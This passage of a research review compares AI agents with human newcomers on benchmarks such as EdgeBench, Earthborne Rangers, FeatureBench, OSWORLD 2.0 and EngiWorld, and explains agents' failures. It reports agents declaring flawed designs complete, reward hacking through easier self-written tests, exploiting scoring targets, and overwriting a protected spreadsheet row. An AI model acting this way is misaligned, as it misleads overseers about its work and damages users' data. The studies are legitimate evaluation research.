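The comparison of maintainers and outside contractors covers four problems from METR's own code. Maintainers scored the work as they would a colleague's. A score of 1 meant they could accept it unchanged, 0.75 meant it had small faults but was acceptable, and 0.25 meant it needed minor changes first.

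| Problem | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part request (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

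Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, which is how the results are usually summarized. The extra time was similar for all four problems, at 64 to 93 minutes, so the results fit equally well with contractors needing a fixed period of a little over an hour to get to know the project.

The two readings differ greatly for longer jobs. If a newcomer needs a fixed amount of extra time, a job that takes a maintainer three hours would take the newcomer about four and a half at most. If the newcomer takes a fixed multiple of the maintainer's time, it would take between 15 and 54 hours. The truth is probably somewhere between, because a bigger job usually involves more of the project. We can't settle the question from four problems, three of which took the maintainer only five minutes.

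Whether a newcomer needs a multiple of an insider's time or a fixed amount of extra time matters for the records from OpenAI, where agents succeed about half the time on jobs that take 2 hours 13 minutes. If that is an insider's time, a newcomer would need at least 11 hours using the ratio, but only about three and a half using the fixed addition. With the fixed addition, the agents would be slightly ahead of a newcomer given three hours instead of far ahead.

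On either interpretation, context was valuable, and the agents, like the contractors, lacked it. Kwa and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on the same code. The agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. The best of them, o1, averaged 0.875 on the missing-file error but scored zero in every attempt at the weighting problem.

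The figures also show that learning can take up much of a three-hour comparison. A newcomer who spends an hour or more finding out how a project works has used at least a third of the time. An agent reads much faster, but it still has to work out what matters and remember it. Whether agents learn well within a single job is a separate question from whether they retain that knowledge months later, and two benchmarks from 2026 seem to have opposite results.

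### The same board game, 30 times

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness, because the game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to know it well from training. The part used in the test takes an experienced person two to four hours to play, so ten playthroughs are equivalent to about 20 to 40 hours of practice.

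Models played 10 or 30 games in a row. They had the rulebook and a database of cards. Epoch AI told them that only the last fifth of their games would count and encouraged them to take notes. Each game started afresh, so a model could benefit from earlier games only through its notes and the condensed record of its session.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly improved. Their scores stayed well below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an experienced player achieved. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but they already did so in their first games.

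Most of the lost points came from fatigue, the game's term for damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets around 15 rounds a day. A random player takes 3.5 per round. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both averaged 2.1, which gave them fewer than eight rounds. They often went straight for an objective without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that caused the damage.

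The models also explored too little. A player builds a deck before each game, and the best deck can score perhaps twice as much as the worst. There were 32 basic types of deck to try, and most of the games were for practice, but each model used a single type in at least half of its games.

To test whether the models were only bad at drawing lessons, Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide based on an experienced player's advice. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggested that the models had trouble applying good lessons as well as finding them, and that perfect memory alone would not have made them experts. A later guide with explicit steps helped more, which weakens this conclusion.

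Newer models learn something from practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it has only two and must do its best immediately. In July 2026 the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one set-up, and other leading models had gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra's average score was above the median human player's.

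According to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, a researcher who works on the benchmark, Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting a single powerful card. The best human player also used the card. Epoch AI has since banned it because it lets players avoid much of the planning that the test is meant to measure.

It is hard to say whether people learn the game faster. Thirteen people completed the test under similar conditions, but Epoch AI compared their final games with their first two, when the players knew the score didn't count. That may exaggerate how much they learned.

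An outside audit of the July version criticised the agents' notes for uncorrected contradictions and for too many anecdotes in place of general strategy. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to measure. Bad notes stop an agent from learning, but writing them is also a failure to organise its work or to see which events mattered.

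### Twelve hours on one problem

*EdgeBench* (2026) gives a much more favourable picture of how agents learn. ByteDance Seed, the Chinese technology company's AI research group, collected 134 tasks in six areas, including software engineering, science, formal mathematics and games. Experts' recorded effort averaged 57 hours per task. The agents worked for 12 hours. They could get feedback by running their own tests at any time, or by submitting their work to a separate judge that scored it against hidden criteria and often commented on what was wrong.

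In one task, the agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave from the original measurements. A GPT-5.5 agent made 224 submissions, but only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a percentage point. After several hours, the judge's scores for each part showed that the agent's estimates of the colliding objects' speed and distance were the main weakness. The agent spent an hour on these and raised that part of its score from 64 to 89. Its overall score rose from 43 to 67 during the run.

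#### The scaling law

Progress on single tasks was uneven, but the average over all 134 followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the average of the best scores reached by time t, S_max is the ceiling that the scores approach, t_mid is the time to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steep the rise is. The curve fitted the results of all five models with an R² of at least 0.997. When ByteDance Seed fitted the curve to only the first six and a half hours, it predicted the rest of the run to within about one point.

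Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve, so it earned three quarters of its final score in the first two hours. A rough fit to its published scores gives a ceiling of about 55 points, half of which it reached in about 50 minutes, and a β close to 1. With those values, each doubling of the time roughly halves the remaining distance to the ceiling, so another 12 hours would add only about two points.

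#### Is the improvement learning?

An agent's best score so far can never fall, so it would rise with occasional luck even if the agent learned nothing. To rule this out, ByteDance Seed ran Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, each with 12 hours per task. In one, the agent worked continuously. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, carrying nothing over between them, and only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the separate attempts 36.1.

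Luck therefore doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the restarted agent lost its unfinished work as well as its experience. On a job that takes an expert a week or more, keeping a half-built program helps a lot, even if the agent learned nothing from building it. A version of the experiment that kept the files and deleted the history, or the reverse, would show how much of the seven points came from learning.

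ByteDance Seed also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It measured learning speed as each model's gain over two hours on 18 tasks where all the models' first attempts scored around 7 out of 100. The gain rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Comparing models with similar first scores reduces the effect of prior knowledge but doesn't remove it. A model that is better at programming will also gain more in two hours, so the trend reflects greater ability as well as faster learning.

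#### Why do the two benchmarks disagree?

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took both tests, so the choice of models doesn't account for the difference in results. The more important difference is that an agent keeps its work in EdgeBench and can improve the same program or analysis for 12 hours, whereas each game of Earthborne Rangers starts from the beginning. An agent playing it therefore benefits only from lessons that apply to the next game.

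The scoring adds to this, because EdgeBench records the best result from any point in the run, while Earthborne Rangers counts only the final games, in which the agent has to play well again. EdgeBench's judge also gives agents feedback on how good their work is and often on where it falls short. In Earthborne Rangers, they have to discover the scored objectives themselves and work out which of many moves lost them the game.

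A three-hour software job is more like an EdgeBench task, since the agent works on one piece of code and can usually test it. Starting a new job in the same company is more like replaying the board game, because the agent has finished the old work and benefits from what it learned doing it. Agents were poor at applying such lessons in July 2026 and somewhat better by October.

### Judging results and learning from few attempts

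Both of Greenblatt's reasons why AIs learn less well from experience than people do concern reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make the actions that led to high scores more likely. He guessed that people learn at work in a similar way, by seeing for themselves or hearing from a colleague that something went well or badly, and then changing what they do. He thought AIs learn in the same basic way, but less well.

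#### Self-verification

The first weakness is in self-verification, the ability to judge one's own work, which has to stay reliable even when the learner is trying to get a good score. Suppose an agent rewards itself whenever its code passes tests it has written. It can get the reward by writing better code or by writing easier tests, and training will reinforce whichever it does. If it writes easier tests, thousands of rounds of training could make it worse at the job.

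Poor self-verification interferes with learning, but it is a general weakness because it also spoils ordinary work, as in the matplotlib run. Reliable outside feedback can make up for it, which may be one reason agents improve so steadily in EdgeBench. Researchers could measure the effect of that feedback by running the same tasks with and without the judge.

#### Sample efficiency

The second weakness is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each attempt. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel roughly estimates that models are a millionth as efficient as people during training. To learn from an attempt, the learner has to work out what caused the good or bad result and then retain the lesson.

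Working out the cause is mostly reasoning, so it belongs with general capability. The best models now do it better than most people in unfamiliar, short games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract games in which players get no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it needed less experience to master each game. But each game is far smaller than a software project. The rules are fixed, the endings are clear, and people attempted about nine games in 90 minutes.

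Retaining the lesson depends much more on how the agent stores its experience. The same report gives Astra's scores with two scaffolds. With one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting. The other preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions, which raised the score to 98.6%. The model was the same, so the lower score reflects the loss of information Astra had already worked out. A person can also lose information by taking poor notes, but doesn't have to rely on notes for everything.

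The results in Earthborne Rangers suggest that the two steps are hard to separate. Epoch AI found that more capable models took better notes and gained more from practice, even though their weights did not change while they played. Better general ability, or better training at keeping notes, was enough to raise the gain from almost nothing to a few objectives.

Poor sample efficiency also matters less when a model can make many attempts. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of perhaps 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon use 10²⁷ in a single training run, or more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. He reasoned that if a model could learn as efficiently as the best people with a similar amount of computing, such a run would produce something vastly superhuman. He expected developers to get very good results without that efficiency, by creating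 many practice environments and letting one model learn for all its copies. Patel would reply that this works only for tasks that a model can practise thousands of times.

### Jobs that last for months

The newcomer argument doesn't apply to a job that someone has done for a year. Patel says people often describe their employees as a net cost for the first six months or more, and the contractors' results show that even a simple change can take an outsider over an hour. An agent that starts every task as an outsider has some of this disadvantage each time. Greenblatt estimates that an AI can learn as much about a codebase in an hour as a person does in a few weeks, which would reduce the disadvantage, but the estimate covers only what the agent can read.

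Kwa and colleagues suggest that longer time horizons could solve much of the problem. They chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees begin to finish their training and contribute around then. An agent that could work effectively for a month might acquire context as an employee does, without any change to its weights.

Learning on the job depends on how much an agent can keep in its context window. In *EdgeBench*, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. Both versions could save files and notes, but these did not fully make up for the smaller window. Patel doubts that developers can keep lengthening the window indefinitely. He argues that people compress their experience when they learn, which helps them apply it to new cases, and he thinks models will have to do the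 same by changing their weights. He also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones.

Opinions differ on how soon this will change. Transformer reports that Amodei thought the problem was easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected the companies to release a first version in 2026 but thought human-level learning could take another 5 to 10 years. The modest gains in Earthborne Rangers fit gradual progress better than a sudden solution, although that test covers only learning through notes and summaries.

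A reader's reply to the December essay suggests that even if AIs need a thousand times as much experience as a person, an AI developer could have tens of thousands of copies gather it at once and use it to train the next version. This could work well for skills that many workplaces share. It would help much less with the unwritten habits of a single team, because only the copies working for that team would see them, and the team's employer might not let the developer train on what they saw.

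## Does the limit differ from one kind of task to another?

The limit differs between kinds of task. When agents build whole features or work across several desktop programs, they often fail to look things up, keep track of requirements or check the result, which suggests poor agentic skill. On open-ended research problems they run out of good ideas, which looks more like limited general ability. No study has compared the causes of failure across all these kinds of work with the same models, so the evidence comes from separate benchmarks that tested different models at different times.

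### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled on tasks that were messy in the way real work is, so they scored each task's messiness by giving it one point for each of 16 features it had. For example, the agent may have to find out something it could not know in advance, work with no easy way to check its answer, or ration a limited resource such as a fixed number of guesses. Two contractors and a researcher labelled the tasks. The average score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

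Messier tasks also tend to take people longer. To separate the two effects, Kwa and colleagues predicted the success rate on each task from how long it takes people, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower relative to the prediction. On a typical METR curve, making a task near an agent's 50% horizon almost 50% longer would lower success by the same amount.

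Most of the 16 features test agentic skill, but some, such as an unfamiliar situation, also test reasoning. The total score does not show which features lowered the success rate. Kwa and colleagues also chose features they expected to be hard for the models of the time, so the effect may be smaller for newer ones. Progress was no slower on messy tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 points in both the messier and tidier groups.

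In one small experiment, making a task messier helped the agent. The task was to find a fact in a folder of research papers, and the original question named "the AR report" as the source. Kwa and colleagues removed that hint and gave the files meaningless names. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. With the original wording, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely. Giving up after one failed search is poor agentic skill, and the hint in the original question made o1 more likely to do it.

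### Code that passes tests but is not good enough

A project's maintainers want code that passes tests and that other people can read and maintain. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, against both standards. The agent attempted 18 jobs from two large open-source projects. These jobs had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of its runs.

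METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand. None was good enough to merge into the project's official code without further work.

| Defect | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
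| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. But only four submissions passed, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them.

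METR divided each model's merge rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge 34% of the time scored 50%. On this scale, the success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

This does not show that agents do worse than a newcomer with three hours. The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. When METR gave four problems from its own code to outside contractors, maintainers could accept only two of the solutions unchanged. METR does not claim the rejections of the agents' work reveal a limit on what the models can do, and it expects better instructions to fix many of them.

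#### Is the missing quality agency, taste or project knowledge?

Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, which are ordinary failures that the tests missed. Rejections for code quality are harder to interpret, because the code may work but be hard to follow or ignore the project's conventions.

Unwritten project knowledge is probably not the main cause of failure in these studies. METR read all 18 jobs in the earlier study and found none that needed private information, since both projects hold their discussions in public. In the later study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, even though it had no more contact with the maintainers than the older model. Missing context still causes some failures. OpenAI points out that the problems in such benchmarks came from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description,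 the accepted code and the tests do not always match.

Missing documentation and tests look like poor agentic skill, because a model can write both and the project contains plenty of examples to copy. Long-winded or fragile code looks more like poor taste, an inability to tell which of two working solutions will be easier to maintain. In one of the 18 jobs, the agent wrote a function for splitting text that checked the types of all three inputs, while the maintainers' version had no type checks. Many programmers consider such checks good practice, but if similar functions in the project leave them out, the agent either did not read those functions or did not see that the pattern mattered.

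Code quality also seems partly separate from the ability to fix bugs. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker. This is consistent with Claude models doing slightly better at software engineering than their general scores predict. A simple further test would be to return each rejected patch to the model and ask whether it meets the project's standards. If the model could find and correct the faults, it was able to judge quality but did not apply that judgment when it wrote the patch.

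### Building whole features

A bug fix usually changes a few lines, while a new feature can involve many files. *FeatureBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 feature-building tasks, created by removing working features from 24 open-source projects. The agent receives a description of the feature and the exact names and inputs of the functions it must provide. In some tasks it starts from nothing. In the others it adds the feature to the remaining code, and a typical solution has 790 lines in 16 files, compared with 33 lines in two files for a SWE-bench problem.

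Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11% of these tasks, although it solved 74% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. It completed only 5% of the features from projects that both benchmarks use, so unfamiliar projects don't explain the difference. Scoring explains part of it, because a typical feature must pass about 63 new tests. Opus 4.5 passed over 40% of those tests on average but still failed most tasks. The tasks are also much longer. Zhou and colleagues did not time people, but a newcomer would probably need far more than three hours to write 790 lines of working code.

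The errors suggest poor agentic skill. The most common was a NameError, which Python reports when code uses a name that hasn't been defined. The agent had typically edited one file without making the matching changes in others. It also guessed the names or parameters of functions in other files instead of opening the files to check. Running the affected code would have exposed many of these errors immediately.

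Zhou and colleagues also let two models see the tests for 30 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 10% to 60%, and GPT-5.1-Codex's from 20% to 63%. Both models could write far more working code than their first scores suggested. But visible tests give an agent a more exact description of the goal as well as a way to check its work, so the gain did not come only from better checking. More time made much less difference. When they raised the limit from 100 steps to 500, Gemini 3 Pro solved only one more task out of 30.

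### Desktop work

Agents did much worse on long office tasks than on programming tasks of similar length. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark that XLANG Lab and collaborators released in June, has 108 tasks such as submitting an expense claim or editing a video. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agent works from screenshots and can click, type or write code.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks and earning 54.8% of the available partial credit. It had scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where a typical task takes about two minutes. Of the models whose results the study analyzed by task length, none completed more than 10% of the tasks that take people 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. People solved every task when they checked the benchmark. On this kind of work, agents in mid-2026 clearly did worse than a skilled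 person with three hours.

The agents could usually carry out each action, but they lost track of the whole job. In one task, they had to process purchase requests while colleagues sent chat messages that changed the rules. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected spreadsheet row instead of adding the approved purchases. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. In other tasks, agents forgot details they had read or submitted an incomplete form without asking the user for the missing evidence. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from errors and repairing them.

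The agent failed in a different way when its screenshot was out of date. On a booking site with a moving pop-up window, it correctly found the close button in its screenshot, but the button had moved by the time it clicked. The agent had understood the page and chosen a sensible action, so it failed because it was too slow to see and act, not because it reasoned or planned poorly. Timing explains few of the failures, however, since only six tasks had a continuously moving screen, while 43 required the agent to keep track of many items.

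Poor agentic skill is the best explanation for most of the rest. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. General capability also matters in some tasks. In one, agents read the dimensions on an engineering drawing and built a plausible-looking bracket with the wrong geometry.

### Engineering software

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in professional engineering software, on tasks such as designing machine parts and laying out circuit boards. A program reopened the finished files and checked properties such as dimensions and electrical connections. On 306 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6.

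Most failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol (87%) and Claude Opus 5 (74%) ended with the model declaring flawed work complete. In one run, the agent cut a tiny fluid channel from the wrong face of a part. In another, it gave a mounting hole the wrong role and then reported that the design met every requirement. Several weaker models more often ran out of turns, especially when they had to work through a graphical interface.

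Gao and colleagues conclude that the strongest models are bad at checking their own work. They probably are, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the categories record how a run ended, not why the design was wrong. If a model usually finishes within the limit, most of its failures will be finished designs that are wrong, whatever caused the errors. An agent also has to know what to measure before it can check a design. A picture, for example, can show that a hole is there without showing that its depth is right. When Gao and colleagues let command-line agents look at images, including pictures of their own designs, Gemini 3.7 Flash improved but Kimi K3 got worse.

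The evidence is better for work that passes between programs. Only 6 of 168 runs succeeded on tasks that required several programs in a set order. Four of these tasks also had a version that kept the engineering goal but let the agent choose its own software and method. All 28 runs failed on the original versions, while 13 of 28 succeeded on the freer ones. The models could therefore reach some of these goals, but not with the required software and method. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when the agent moved it to another program, and in another, a table had the wrong column name. Checking each file after the transfer would have caught both errors. However, the comparison covers only four tasks, and the freer versions were also easier to pass because only the final design counted.

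### Open-ended optimisation

Some research work is never finished, because a better result is always possible. METR developed its expenditure horizon for such work. The horizon is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. METR (2026) compares the work to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach and then gets stuck, while a taller person picks more slowly but can keep going. Running the agent again does not double the harvest, because the low apples are already gone.

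The results from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, are consistent with this. METR calculated the horizons under three assumptions about how much people spend on labour to gain 1% in speed.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's main estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
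| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

An agent's gain at a given level of spending is its horizon divided by the assumed human cost. GPT-5.5 had gained about 0.92% after spending $2,300 and about 0.94% after spending $9,400. At METR's main estimate of the human cost, spending that extra $7,100 on people would have produced a gain of almost 3%.

The table also shows that the comparison with a person depends on that estimate. Under the main estimate, the agents beat a person given three hours, but if people can gain 1% for $1,000, the agents fall behind once the person has been paid for roughly an hour. However, the agents' budgets included computing, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, while METR counted only labour for people. METR expects a more economical set-up to save money but not to raise the agents' final gain much.

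Agents mostly made small changes to existing settings. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, many of them combinations of the same few numbers. The contest's maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". He or she judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge, but these accounted for only 50% to 60% of the gain in speed. Some of the others worked only because they exploited the exact target, for example by skipping part of the training once the model had almost reached it. GPT-5.5's best idea was more substantial. The agent found from its timing records that preparing the data was slow, and redesigned that part of the program.

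More money did not remove this limit, and neither did a scaffold that pushed agents to continue when they tried to stop. The agents may have lacked the general ability to think of better ideas, or they may have shown poor agentic skill by settling for easy ideas instead of trying ambitious ones. The long plateau is slight evidence for a lack of ideas. A contributor to the contest said that for humans, too, "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

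Cost is much less of a problem when a task has a clear end. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost.

### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. On software, competitive programming, contest maths and hard science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through a browser or desktop were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system was growing much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

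As in the WeirdML comparison, a lack of agentic skill should have made horizons much shorter on software than on maths and science questions. The horizons were similar, which suggests that general capability mattered more than agentic skill on tidy software tasks in 2025. However, METR estimated many of the human times, and for some benchmarks it had only overall scores and had to assume the slope of the curve.

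The main limit within a field can also change quickly. The original *OSWorld* attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. By June 2026, in *OSWORLD 2.0*, basic mouse and keyboard control was no longer the main problem, and losing track of information had become a much larger one.

Cybersecurity looks more like software than like desktop work. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since performed well above that trend.

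The table below lists the main failure observed in each kind of work and the explanation that failure best supports. It includes the small bugs that no agent fixed, METR's tests of research judgment and the long jobs that Patel had in mind. It leaves out OpenAI's success rates by kind of work because they don't show why agents failed.

| Kind of task | Main observed failure | Explanation it best supports |
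|---|---|---|
| Small bugs that no agent fixed | Changing the wrong part of the program | General capability |
| Messy tasks with little feedback | Guessing instead of looking for information | Agency |
| Patches for a well-run project | Working code that maintainers would reject | Agency and taste, with some missing project knowledge |
| Whole features | Broken links between files and guessed functions | Agency |
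| Long desktop jobs | Lost requirements and missed updates | Agency |
| Desktop tasks with moving screens | Clicking where a button used to be | Slow perception and action, which none of the three explanations covers |
| Engineering design in one program | Declaring a flawed design complete | Agency or general capability |
| Engineering work across several programs | Errors when files move between programs | Agency |
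| Open-ended optimisation | Running out of useful improvements | General capability, with some poor agency |
| Designing new evaluations | Designs that researchers would not use | General capability, especially taste |
| Jobs that last for months | Lacking a team's unwritten knowledge | Learning on the job |
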